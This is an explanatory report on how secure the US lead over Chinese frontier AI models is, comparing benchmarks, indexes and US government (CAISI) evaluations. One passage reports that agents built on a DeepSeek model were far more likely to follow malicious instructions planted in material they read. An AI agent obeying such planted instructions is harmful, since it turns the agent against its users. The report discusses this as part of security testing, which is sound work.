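# The US Lead over China in Frontier AI: How Secure It Is and What a Narrow Gap Means for Military and Security Use

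## The question and the background it needs

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date. It can write and run software, read documents and images, and use other programs to work through long tasks. US companies, chiefly Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, have led the field since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. The Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) have followed them. Some experts put the United States three years or more ahead in 2022. By July 2026, *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (Chow, 2026) described a lead of weeks.

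The US government treats this lead as a matter of national security. In October 2022 it introduced the first of its current export controls, which restrict the sale of advanced chips, chipmaking tools and related services to China. DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026) reports that Washington regards the lead as critical because whoever controls the most advanced systems is likely to dominate militarily as well as economically. That view holds only if the United States can stay ahead and if a lead of a few months is useful to an army or a security service, which may take longer than that to approve a piece of software.

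### Open weights, closed models and compute

A model consists mostly of parameters, or weights, which are numbers that training adjusts until the outputs are useful. MiniMax M4, the newest large Chinese model, has 2.74 trillion parameters and uses 66 billion of them to process each token (a word or piece of a word), according to TechNode's *MiniMax launches M4 flagship model with million-token context and domestic chip support* (2026).

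The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on servers it controls, and customers use the model through an app or a paid programming interface. The developer can therefore log what they do, refuse some requests and cut off an account. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, and anyone with enough hardware can run and modify the model. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate* (Franzen, 2026) reported that DeepSeek put V4.1-Flash online in September 2026 under the MIT licence, which permits commercial use. A military unit could copy such a model to machines with no outside connection without the developer knowing, and the developer could not recall the copies. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Moonshot removed hacking data before it released the model's weights. After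 the release, Moonshot would have had no control over what users added.

For some years "closed" almost always meant American and "open" almost always meant Chinese, but that no longer holds. Alibaba did not release the weights of its November flagship (Stan, 2026, *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*). MiniMax ranks M4 among open-source models, yet in early December the *MiniMax-M4* page from Artificial Analysis, a company that scores models on a basket of tests, still listed it as proprietary.

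Compute is the computing power, mostly from specialised chips, that developers use to train models, run experiments and serve users. Training has two main stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict enormous quantities of text and other data. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks, and the training process strengthens whatever led to success. MiniMax used the equivalent of 20% of M4's pre-training compute for reinforcement learning, and the Chinese reviewer 有机大橘子 (2026), in *测了两天，简单来说一说MiniMax M4吧*, reports that the company plans to raise that figure to 50%.

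A laboratory uses compute to test many designs that the public never sees, and reinforcement learning and evaluation together take 30–40% of MiniMax's research and development compute. Every answer to a user takes compute too. Serving and training have also become harder to separate, because a model in reinforcement learning has to produce vast numbers of attempts, which is the same work as answering customers. A shortage of chips limits a company's products and its research at once. *China’s AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration* (Chi and Xu, 2026) reports that at an event in Shanghai on December 6, MiniMax's founder, Yan Junjie, gave M4 a mark of 50 out of 100 and named limited computing power as the biggest constraint.

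### What "the lead" can mean

Most comparisons measure the US lead by setting the best released US model against the best released Chinese one. The main advantage of this measure is that outsiders can test both models.

Comparing products on sale leaves out models that companies have but do not yet sell. When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were already building GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead*. A comparison at that time therefore probably understated what the US companies had. Chinese companies are also developing new models. TechNode's *DeepSeek V5 identifiers surface in official Harness code repository* (2026) reported that names for a DeepSeek V5 appeared in the company's public code in October, and MiniMax has begun work on M4.1. Nobody outside the companies can measure the gap between unreleased models, but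 it may be the gap that matters for security, since a government could get access to a model before the public does.

A country can also lead in putting models to use, which requires chips to run them on, skilled staff, usable data and permission to change procedures. DW credits China with the edge in pricing and deployment. Deployment figures need care, however, because a count of agents or factories shows that adoption has started but gives little idea of how much work the models do. Xinhua's *综述丨模型迭代注重效能 应用治理同步推进* (2026) reports that 34 Chinese factories, which the government has named as leaders in automation, have developed over 1,000 industrial AI agents and use more than 300 million tokens a day. When Artificial Analysis tested M4, one run of its tests took in 13.9 billion tokens, about six weeks of the factories' reported use.

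### Lag and capability gap

"The gap" can mean two different things, and much of the disagreement about China comes from confusing them. The lag is the time, in months, between a US model reaching a level of capability and a Chinese model matching it. The capability gap is the difference in measured ability between two models on the same date, in test points or odds of success. Near-parity means a lag so short, or a capability gap so small, that most users would not notice it.

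A lead can grow in test points while staying the same in months, as an invented example shows. Suppose the best US model scores 100 on a test in month 0, and the top US score then rises by 2 points a month for a year and by 4 points a month after that. Chinese models follow the same path six months later.

| Month | Best US score | Best Chinese score | Lag | Capability gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
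| 12 | 124 | 112 | 6 months | 12 points |
| 15 | 136 | 118 | 6 months | 18 points |
| 18 | 148 | 124 | 6 months | 24 points |

The capability gap doubles even though the lag stays the same. In general, if C(t) is the best US score in month t and the lag is L months, the gap is C(t) − C(t − L), which equals L times the average monthly progress over the last L months. Faster progress at the frontier therefore increases the number of points each month of lag represents. If US progress stopped in month 18, the gap would be gone by month 24 if Chinese developers just continued on their existing path.

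The score gap and the time lag cannot substitute for each other. A twelve-point gap may make no noticeable difference to someone drafting e-mails but be decisive for someone breaking into a defended network, and the score alone does not show how much it matters for a given task. China's lag behind the newest US model can be measured only once a Chinese model matches it. Until then, any figure is a forecast or an estimate from older models.

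Estimates of the US lead also depend on which release dates they use. Moonshot offered Kimi K3 as a service on July 16 and released the weights 11 days later, on July 27. DeepSeek previewed V4 Pro in April and issued the formal version on August 13, as AsiaOne's *DeepSeek releases official V4 Pro model as it steps up expansion* (2026) reported, so the choice of date can change an estimate by almost four months. DeepSeek also said the August version was much better at agent work, meaning long tasks that a model carries out largely by itself. On July 31, DeepSeek's *Change Log* had already listed benchmark results for the smaller V4-Flash that were well above those of the April preview.

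### The releases so far

The table lists the releases that have done most to shape opinion about the lead. It omits many others, particularly on the US side.

| Date | US releases | Chinese releases |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | – | DeepSeek R1 |
| November 2025 | – | Kimi K2 Thinking (Moonshot) |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | DeepSeek V4 Pro, preview |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) |
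| July 2026 | – | Kimi K3 (Moonshot) |
| August 2026 | – | GLM-5.3 (Z.ai); DeepSeek V4 Pro, formal release |
| October 2026 | – | Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot) |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic); GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | Qwen4-Max (Alibaba); GLM-5.4 (Z.ai) |
| December 2026 | – | MiniMax M4 |

DeepSeek's R1 upset stock markets around the world because it came close to US models at lower cost. GLM-5.2 was the first Chinese model to reach the global top three on a major benchmark, according to *China's Zhipu AI sparks new 'DeepSeek moment' with cost-effective coding model* (Shen, 2026). A month later, Artificial Analysis ranked Kimi K3 third in overall intelligence, behind Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026) called Kimi K3 the largest open-weight model to date.

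By mid-September Kimi K3 had fallen to ninth, behind newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI (ABC News, *As the world debates the risks of AI*, 2026). Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, also lost its place quickly. When it came out on October 23, it scored 55, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 and ahead of Gemini 4 Argon, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 at 53 each (Willison, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, 2026). Six weeks later 有机大橘子 counted eleven models above it, all of them closed. Part of that fall may be due to a change in the tests, since Kimi K3.1 Pro's own score had dropped from 55 to 47, most likely because Artificial Analysis had moved to a harder set. Still, the US lead will look nearly gone to anyone who judges it in the week of a big Chinese release, and comfortable after the next round of US releases.

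At the start of December 2026, the leading US models were Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4. Among Chinese models, Kimi K3.1 Pro and MiniMax M4 were tied at 47 points from Artificial Analysis, and which is better depends on the task. IT之家's *MiniMax M4获Artificial Analysis 47分，下一代M4.1已在开发中* (2026) gives M4 33% on a test of changes to whole code repositories, against 25% for Kimi K3.1 Pro, 28% for GLM-5.4 and 26% for Qwen4-Max. On Terminal-Bench 4.1, where a model works through a computer's command line, Kimi K3.1 Pro leads M4 by 68% to 56%. MiniMax expects M4.1 to narrow the gap with Claude Opus 5.5 but does not promise to pass it. 有机大橘子 has heard that other Chinese developers have put off their next releases until January.

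Alibaba said Qwen4-Max beat both Claude Fable 5.1 and Kimi K3.1 Pro on coding, according to Bloomberg's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026). Developers' own charts are weak evidence for such claims, and two of them give conflicting results for Terminal-Bench 4.0. Moonshot's Kimi blog put Claude Opus 5.5 narrowly ahead of Kimi K3.1 Pro, by 66.4% to 65.7%. Alibaba's chart, as Stan relays it, had Kimi K3.1 ahead of Opus 5.5, by 67.2 to 59.6, with Qwen4-Max behind both at 48.5.

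### The answers on offer

Some expect the United States to keep its lead because progress in AI depends on chips, and US companies have more and better ones. Others think Chinese companies can gain access to US technology too quickly for the lead to last, through smuggled chips and distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of a stronger one so that it acquires some of the stronger model's abilities. How much these methods contribute to China's progress is disputed. Anthropic has accused Moonshot and other Chinese laboratories of industrial-scale distillation, while Beijing calls such charges baseless. Giulia Neaher of the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, told DW that Moonshot's Kimi K3 model owed much of its success to talent, infrastructure and resources.

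People also disagree, along different lines, about what the lead is worth. One view is that near-parity is enough for business but not for security. The technology specialist Alvin Graylin made the commercial argument to DW, saying that for 98% of customers, a difference of 1 to 2% does not justify paying ten to twenty times as much. His 98% figure is a guess. The security argument depends on armed forces and security services belonging to the remaining 2%, because they have opponents who are trying to beat them.

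Others say that adoption matters more than having the best model. *Better Models Aren't Enough* (Lucia, 2026) describes a Chinese industry that is turning to cost, products and paying users. Xinhua reports that a United Nations scientific panel has told governments they can gain AI capability without building frontier models. Still others argue that what Chinese models can do matters more than how far they trail US models, because a freely available model that can break into a power company's network is dangerous even if a US laboratory has a better one.

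## What public benchmarks and leaderboards show

Estimates of China's lag depend heavily on which tests they include. When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, people drew opposite conclusions from the public test results. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute argued in a report entitled "China has caught up in frontier AI" that the model had overturned the usual belief in a lag of six to eight months, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S. to couple of weeks*. The blogger scaling01 (2026) answered no in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* and put the lag at 4.4 to 5.3 months, but calculated only about 1.5 months for the same model from Artificial Analysis's scores.

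### One scale from many tests

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Most are informative for only a year or two, because early models fail nearly all the tasks and later ones pass nearly all of them. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, addresses this by combining many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index.

The method comes from item response theory, which examiners developed for human test-takers. It assumes that the chance of a right answer depends on the ability of the person and the difficulty of the question. Epoch treats a whole benchmark as the question. Each model has a capability C. Each benchmark has a difficulty D, which is the capability at which a model scores 50%, and a slope s, which sets how steeply scores rise around that point. The expected score is then:

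score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

A computer estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, choosing the values that bring the predicted scores closest to the real ones. Two models can be compared without being run on the same benchmarks, as long as results from enough other models connect those benchmarks. Epoch scores only models with at least four benchmark results.

The formula also shows why a percentage gap on a single test is a poor guide to how far apart two models are in capability. For example, two models with capabilities of 157.3 and 162.5 could be tested on three invented benchmarks that all have a slope of 0.15.

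| Benchmark | Difficulty | Weaker model scores | Stronger model scores | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 135 | 96.6% | 98.4% | 1.8 points |
| Medium | 160 | 40.0% | 59.3% | 19.3 points |
| Very hard | 185 | 1.5% | 3.3% | 1.8 points |

Each row shows the same two models. They look equal on the easy test, the stronger model is far ahead on the medium test, and both look useless on the very hard test, although the stronger model succeeds twice as often.

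Only differences between scores on Epoch's scale are meaningful, because the numbers themselves are arbitrary. Epoch set Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150. As a rough guide, Epoch noted when it launched the index that 5 points corresponded to about a doubling of the time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate.

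Because the index is a single number, a model that is excellent in one field and ordinary elsewhere gets a modest score. A Chinese model that was very good at writing software for drones, for example, could be overlooked. Epoch also takes some results from developers' own reports, which may be selective. It adds its own test runs and results from independent leaderboards to reduce that bias.

### From points to months

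For each day since 2023, Epoch AI took the best Chinese model available and calculated how long ago the leading US model had last been no better. It counted scores within one point of each other as equal. The Chinese lag averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14. The maximum came from GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023 and no Chinese model matched until May 2024. Every model at the top of Epoch's index from 2023 until the data ended in December 2025 was American. At that point, no Chinese model had passed OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025.

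The more recent *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) found that open-weight models trailed closed ones by an average of four months, and by an average of 8 points in capability, between January and late May 2026. These two figures seem inconsistent, because Epoch AI calculates that the best score on the index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that pace an 8-point gain takes almost seven months (8 ÷ 14 × 12 = 6.9).

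Most of the difference comes from the rule for when one model has caught up with another. Epoch AI refitted the index many times on random resamples of the benchmark results, which gave a range of plausible scores for each model. An open-weight model counted as level with an older closed model if it scored higher in as few as 5% of the resamples. This rule is generous because a model that is probably worse can still count as level. When Epoch required the open-weight model's central score to be higher, the lag rose from four months to six. The remaining month is within the margin of error, since the 90% interval for the gap is 7 to 11 points, or six to nine and a half months. A straight trend line also smooths over the jumps in scores that come with new models.

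Under the 5% rule, less certain scores make it easier for a weaker model to count as equal to a stronger one, so poorer data make the lag look shorter. Six months is the better figure for judging when a Chinese or open model actually reached a given level.

The seven-month and four-month estimates use different rules and different groups of models, so they do not show that the lag shrank. Epoch AI had earlier put the open-weight lag at three months for January 2023 to October 2025, so on that comparison the gap had widened slightly by 2026. Part of the reason may be that Meta, a US company, used to make some of the best open-weight models. In July 2024 its Llama 3.1 scored 129.0 on the index, against 125.3 for Alibaba's Qwen2. By early 2026 the leading open-weight models were Chinese, so the open-weight lag and China's lag had become nearly the same thing.

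A lag of the same length also means a larger gap in scores than it used to. Epoch AI found that the best score rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before. The change came around the time developers began to rely on reinforcement learning to train "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. A seven-month lag amounts to about 3.5 points at the 6 points a year that Epoch measured for the older kind of model, and to more than 8 points at 14 points a year.

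### The latest values

Epoch AI published a full set of scores as they stood on September 1, 2026. These were the top three models from each country:

| Model | Country | Release in 2026 | Score | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | US | June 9 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | US | April 23 | 161.7 | 159.0–164.9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | US | July 24 | 161.6 | 158.9–164.7 |
| Kimi K3 | China | July 16 | 157.3 | 154.7–159.7 |
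| Qwen 3.8 Max | China | August 2 | 156.4 | 154.6–158.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (formal release) | China | August 13 | 155.2 | 153.5–157.2 |

The capability gap was 5.2 points. By Epoch's rule of thumb, that means the best US model could handle tasks about twice as long as the best Chinese model could.

Kimi K3's score falls between those of two OpenAI models, GPT-5.3 Codex (156.2, released on February 5) and GPT-5.4 Pro (158.6, released on March 5). Measured from those release dates, Kimi K3 was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind when it came out, the same range that scaling01 had reached from preliminary data. The day before, the best Chinese model was Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max at 153.6, which was seven to eight months behind by the same calculation. Kimi K3's release therefore cut the lag by almost three months. By September 1, with no better Chinese model out, the lag had grown back to between six and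 seven months.

US progress had also paused, as no model on the list beat Claude Fable 5 in the twelve weeks after its release. If the best score had followed Epoch's trend line, it would have reached about 165 by the end of August, so a good part of that summer's narrowing came from US companies not releasing a better model. The September scores don't include models released since then in either country.

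Estimates of the lag in months are highly uncertain. Kimi K3's lag at release would have been seven to eight months if its true score lay at the bottom of its uncertainty interval, and three or four months if it lay at the top. Scores also change after publication because Epoch AI refits the whole index whenever new results come in. GPT-5.5 Pro had not changed, but its score rose from 159.4 in the data Epoch AI used in May to 161.7 in September, a revision equal to two months of progress at the frontier.

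DeepSeek V4 Pro's score rose from 149.2 in the preview to 155.2 in the formal version, a gain equal to about five months of progress at the frontier.

### Why another index gives six weeks

Artificial Analysis builds its index differently from Epoch, choosing the tests and setting their weights by hand. As scaling01 points out, tests of agent work and short programming problems make up 58% of the total, and the calculation does not adjust for how hard each test is. Kimi K3 trailed the US frontier by 1.2 to 1.6 months on this index, less than a third of its lag on Epoch's.

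scaling01 concludes that the Artificial Analysis index measures everyday usefulness and should not stand for general ability. That seems fair, though it does not make the shorter figure wrong. A company that wants an assistant for routine programming cares about routine programming, and there the lag may really have been about six weeks. Kimi K3 was also level with Claude Fable 5 at writing kernels, the low-level programs that make AI chips run efficiently. This skill speeds up AI research itself. But a defence ministry that needs a model for unfamiliar and difficult problems would learn more from Epoch's scale, which takes the difficulty of each test into account.

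When scaling01 extended the two indexes' trend lines, they also gave opposite forecasts. Chinese models would overtake American ones in late 2027 on the Artificial Analysis index, but never on Epoch's. Neither forecast deserves much weight, because both assume that the two countries' progress will continue unchanged for a year or more, and the Artificial Analysis index cannot go above 100.

The lags so far measure how much earlier a US model was as good as a given Chinese model. scaling01 also forecast how long China would take to match Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released to a limited group in April 2026. Epoch had no score for Mythos, so scaling01 estimated one of 161 from figures that Anthropic had published on a similar scale. The trend for Chinese models is projected to reach 161 in March 2027, 11 months after the Mythos release, with a range of roughly nine to 14 months.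 Moonshot's own trend is steeper and would reach 161 in late December 2026. The best Chinese score was still 157.3 on September 1, so the lag behind Mythos was already almost five months.

This forward-looking lag is longer because a backward-looking one starts from what the follower has already achieved. A government that wants to know how long a new US capability will stay exclusive needs the forward-looking figure.

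### Votes on Arena

The best-known claim that the US lead has disappeared comes from Stanford University's AI Index, an annual survey of the field. The 2026 edition said the performance gap had "effectively closed", as Business Today (2026) reported. It also said that US and Chinese models had traded the lead several times since early 2025, that DeepSeek's R1 had briefly tied for the lead in February 2025, and that Anthropic's best model was 2.7% ahead in March 2026.

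The 2.7% comes from Arena, a public website where visitors type a request, see answers from two unnamed models, and pick the better one. Arena calculates a rating for each model from many such votes, much as chess federations rate players. In March 2026 the top US model had 1,503 points and the top Chinese model had 1,464, a difference of 39 points, or 2.7% of the Chinese model's score.

That percentage has no useful meaning. A rating predicts how often one model will beat another, and only the difference between the two ratings enters the formula:

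chance that A wins = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(A − B)/400))

With a 39-point difference, the higher-rated model is expected to win 56% of the time. Adding 1,000 points to every Arena rating would leave all the predictions unchanged but make the gap 1.6% in percentage terms, while subtracting 1,000 points would make it 8.4%. Epoch's scale has the same property, so calling Kimi K3 3% worse than Claude Fable 5 would be just as meaningless.

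Arena found that visitors preferred the US model's answer about 56 times in 100. For a product that writes letters or explains recipes, that is near-parity. The result is much weaker evidence about hard tasks, because any strong model can handle many of the requests on a public website, and the vote then depends on tone or layout. Suppose that four in five requests are of this kind and split evenly. The US model would then have to win about 80% of the rest to reach 56% overall. Nobody outside Arena can tell from the rating alone whether the lead is small on all kinds of tasks or large on a few.

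Voters also cannot easily check answers beyond their knowledge. Preference rankings therefore measure how good an answer looks to a typical visitor. On Arena's web design leaderboard, where appearance is the main criterion, scaling01 found Kimi K3 ahead of every US model, including Claude Fable 5.

The claim about trading the lead also depends on this kind of measurement. DeepSeek's R1 scored 139.7 on Epoch AI's index, 3 points below OpenAI's o1, which had come out a month earlier. Ordinary users could not tell the two models apart in early 2025, but harder tests showed a difference.

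### LiveBench and the 3% figure

Bloomberg Intelligence, Bloomberg's research arm, tracks the gap between US and Chinese models on LiveBench, a set of questions and tasks with checkable answers. In June 2026 it put the gap at 6%, down from 9% in May and an average of 10 to 15% over the previous twelve months, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October it put the gap at 3%, which China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported as the lowest on record.

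*最新报告：美国对华AI领先优势降至3%，历史最低* (2026), a report by the Chinese news site 观察者网, gives the scores behind the October figure. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash scored 81.1 and the best Anthropic model scored 83.4, a difference of 2.3 points, or 2.8% of the higher score. LiveBench scores run from 0 to 100, and zero means that a model got nothing right, so a percentage makes more sense here than it does for Arena. The percentage still depends on whether one compares points scored or points lost. DeepSeek's model lost 18.9 points and Anthropic's lost 16.6, so the Chinese model lost 14% more. The 14% figure may better describe the gap for a user who has to find and fix errors.

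More than one company also contributed to the fall from 6% to 3%. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did most to narrow the gap in June, and DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash narrowed it again in September. This is evidence that China's position does not depend on one lucky success, since several developers can get this close. But V4.1-Flash ranked only sixth, and only three of the top 15 models were Chinese. Robert Lea, the analyst who wrote the report, warned that such rankings change. LiveBench's organisers also replace questions from time to time to keep them out of training data, so the May and October percentages may come from slightly different tests.

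### Longer pieces of work

Armed forces and companies increasingly want models that can finish long jobs alone, and results on such jobs can differ sharply from question-and-answer scores. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* includes a test of professional tax work, in which an attempt passes only if it meets 95% of a detailed marking scheme. Claude Sonnet 5.5 did best, passing 10.8% of attempts. GPT-6 Astra passed 4.8% and Gemini 4 Argon 3.2%. Among the Chinese models, Hy4 Preview passed 1.6%, a later build of DeepSeek V4.1-Flash 1.2% and GLM-5.3 0.4%, while Kimi K3 and Qwen 3.8 Max passed none.

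DeepSeek's model reached 97% of the best US score on LiveBench but only one ninth of the best US score on tax work. Small weaknesses add up over a long task. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time and one that does so 97% of the time would look almost identical on a single step. If a job has twenty steps and every one must be right, the first model finishes 82% of jobs and the second finishes 54%.

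The tax results call for some caution. Under a strict pass mark, an attempt that meets 90% of the requirements scores the same as one that meets none, which exaggerates the difference between models that both come close. The Chinese models' success rates are also too close to zero to rank them against each other. US models vary widely, and Google's smaller Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 0.8%, below DeepSeek. If the tasks cover US tax rules, they may also favour US developers. Still, five of the best-known Chinese developers all finished below every US flagship on the list, which is hard to attribute to chance.

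### Published questions, chosen tests and full marks

Public tests appear to inflate the scores of Chinese models more than those of American ones. Once questions and answers are on the internet, they can end up in a model's training text, and the model may then remember an answer it could not have worked out. A developer can also train on many tasks that closely resemble a popular benchmark, which is legitimate but raises the score more than the ability. Epoch AI reports that open-weight models tend to compare less well with closed models on private tests than on public ones, and thinks their developers probably tune harder for the public ones. Its estimate of the gap may therefore be too small.

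A held-out test, whose questions have not been published, avoids the problem. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems, most of which Epoch keeps private. scaling01 noted that Kimi K3 did worse on it than GPT-5.2 Pro, which was then seven months old. Seven months is longer than the lag of four or five months that the full index gave for Kimi K3, and closer to the eight months that the US government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has estimated for a leading Chinese model. But one weak result in mathematics does not prove that Moonshot tuned for public tests, since the company may have put its effort elsewhere.

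Moonshot, like US companies, chooses which benchmarks to publish. It published 35 results for Kimi K3, and the model beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. Of the 35 tests, 24 concerned images or agent work and eight concerned programming. scaling01 found that none covered demanding mathematics, long documents or cyber security, and that the results did not show how many tokens the model used to reach its answers. The results reasonably suggest that Kimi K3 was close to the best US models at programming, but they cannot support a claim about overall ability, and they leave out the subjects that matter most to a security service.

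The best models are nearing the maximum score on the hardest public tests. When OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra, it reported scores of 98% on the top tier of FrontierMath, 99.9% on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 and 100% on ExploitBench, a test of hacking skill. A model with full marks cannot improve its score, so its lead on that test can no longer grow. A Chinese model that reaches 95% next spring will look nearly equal, even if US models have improved far beyond what the test can measure.

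This already seems to affect Epoch's index. When few benchmarks are hard enough to challenge the best models, their scores become less certain. In Epoch AI's September data, the 90% interval is 3.2 points wide for o3, released in April 2025, and 6.4 points wide for Claude Fable 5. Some of the difference may be because newer models have been tested on fewer benchmarks. At the current pace, 6.4 points equal five and a half months of progress, about as long as the lag.

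## What US government tests show

CAISI, the US government's AI testing body, uses some held-out tests. It also downloads Chinese models and runs them on servers it controls, so the developers cannot see its questions. Between September 2025 and July 2026, it published four general evaluations of Chinese models. The best known put DeepSeek V4 Pro eight months behind the US frontier, while DeepSeek's own results suggested a gap of about two months.

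### The evaluations of 2025

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which announced the first results in September 2025 in *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four from OpenAI and Anthropic. The best US model beat DeepSeek's best, V3.1, on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in software engineering and cyber security, where the US model solved over 20% more tasks.

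CAISI also tested how easily an outsider could make a model act against its user. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as those built on US frontier models to follow malicious instructions planted in material they read. This would be a greater concern for an army than for most companies, since an enemy may have written some of what its agents read.

The second evaluation covered Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025. CAISI judged it the most capable Chinese model at the time, but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. It scored 56% on SWE-Bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real open-source software, compared with 55% for V3.1 and 67% for Anthropic's older Claude Opus 4. It had largely caught up in mathematics, scoring 93.1% on problems from a Stanford competition for school students, compared with 91.8% for OpenAI's GPT-5.

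### From single tasks to one score

Like Epoch AI, CAISI uses item response theory, but it treats every task within a benchmark as a question of its own. The formula is:

p_ij = σ(θ_i − δ_j) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ_i − δ_j)))

Here p_ij is the chance that model i solves task j, θ_i is the model's ability and δ_j is the task's difficulty. The logistic function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1.

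CAISI's formula, unlike Epoch's, has no slope for each task. CAISI therefore assumes that every task separates strong models from weak ones equally sharply, although real tasks vary. It says it chose the simpler formula because it predicts results well.

CAISI reports ability in points. If one model is d points ahead of another, its odds of success on any given task are 10^(d/400) times as high, so a 400-point lead means ten times the odds. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a 90% chance means odds of 9 to 1.

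CAISI gave equal weight to five domains in its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro: cyber security, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It also weighted the benchmarks within each domain equally. CAISI ran nine benchmarks on V4 Pro, two of which were held out. One is PortBench, which CAISI built. A model must rewrite a command-line program in another programming language, and hidden test cases check the result. The other is a restricted set of puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning. Its owners call the set "semi-private" because a few outside organisations may have seen it.

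### DeepSeek V4 Pro in detail

On May 1, CAISI published the results of its tests of the preview version that DeepSeek released in April 2026. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 the same week as the preview.

| Domain | Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 71% | 46% | 32% | 32% |
| Software | SWE-Bench Verified | 81% | 79% | 73% | 74% |
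| Software | PortBench (held out) | 78% | 60% | 41% | 44% |
| Science | FrontierScience | 79% | 72% | 74% | 74% |
| Science | GPQA-Diamond | 96% | 91% | 87% | 90% |
| Reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 (held out) | 79% | 63% | – | 46% |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME 2025 | 100% | 92% | 90% | 97% |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96% | 95% | 93% | 96% |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 99% | 94% | 92% | 96% |
| All | Ability in points | 1,260 | 999 | 749 | 800 |

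In mathematics, V4 Pro nearly matched GPT-5.5 and clearly beat Claude Opus 4.6. But the mathematics tests come from school competitions, and every model in the table scored at least 90% on them, so they are too easy to show a large gap. V4 Pro trailed GPT-5.5 by 34 percentage points on PortBench and 33 on ARC-AGI-2.

GPT-5.5's overall lead of 460 points means its odds of solving a given task were 10^(460/400), or about 14, times V4 Pro's. On a task that GPT-5.5 solves 90% of the time, its odds are 9 to 1. V4 Pro's odds on the same task are 9/14.1, or 0.64 to 1, which is a 39% chance.

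| GPT-5.5 solves | V4 Pro solves |
|---|---|
| 99% | 88% |
| 90% | 39% |
| 50% | 7% |
| 10% | 0.8% |

V4 Pro is nearly as useful as GPT-5.5 on routine work that GPT-5.5 almost never gets wrong, but it mostly fails on work at the edge of GPT-5.5's ability. A user who can check the result may let the weaker model try again. Five independent attempts, each with a 39% chance of success, would give a 91% chance of at least one success. But a model often fails the same task in the same way each time, so retries recover only part of the difference, and each one takes more compute.

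Averaging over easy and hard tasks hides much of the difference between models, so the scores in the first table can imply a gap smaller than a factor of 14. On PortBench, for example, the odds implied by 78% and 44% differ by a factor of only 4.5. Suppose half the tasks in a test have a difficulty of 300 points and half 1,700. By the formula, GPT-5.5 would solve 99.6% of the easy tasks and 7.4% of the hard ones, and V4 Pro would solve 94.7% and 0.6%. GPT-5.5's odds would be 14 times as high on every task, but the averages would be 53.5% and 47.6%.

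CAISI estimated an eight-month lag because it found V4 Pro about as capable as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released in August 2025. If GPT-5 scored about 800 points, the US frontier had gained roughly 54 points a month since that release. CAISI's margin of error for V4 Pro, 28 points either way, therefore equals about two weeks of US progress. The choice of tests and how they were run could shift the estimated lag by much more.

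### Why DeepSeek's results suggested two months

CAISI inferred the two-month figure from DeepSeek's benchmark table, in which V4 Pro looks about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were both about two months old at the time. DeepSeek's own technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), put the model's reasoning about three to six months behind the frontier.

V4 Pro came first or close to first on many of the tests DeepSeek reported. It was rated higher than GPT-5.4 in competitive programming (3,206 against 3,168) and nearly matched Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench Verified (80.6% against 80.8%). But on Apex, a difficult mathematics test, it scored 38%, while GPT-5.4 scored 54%.

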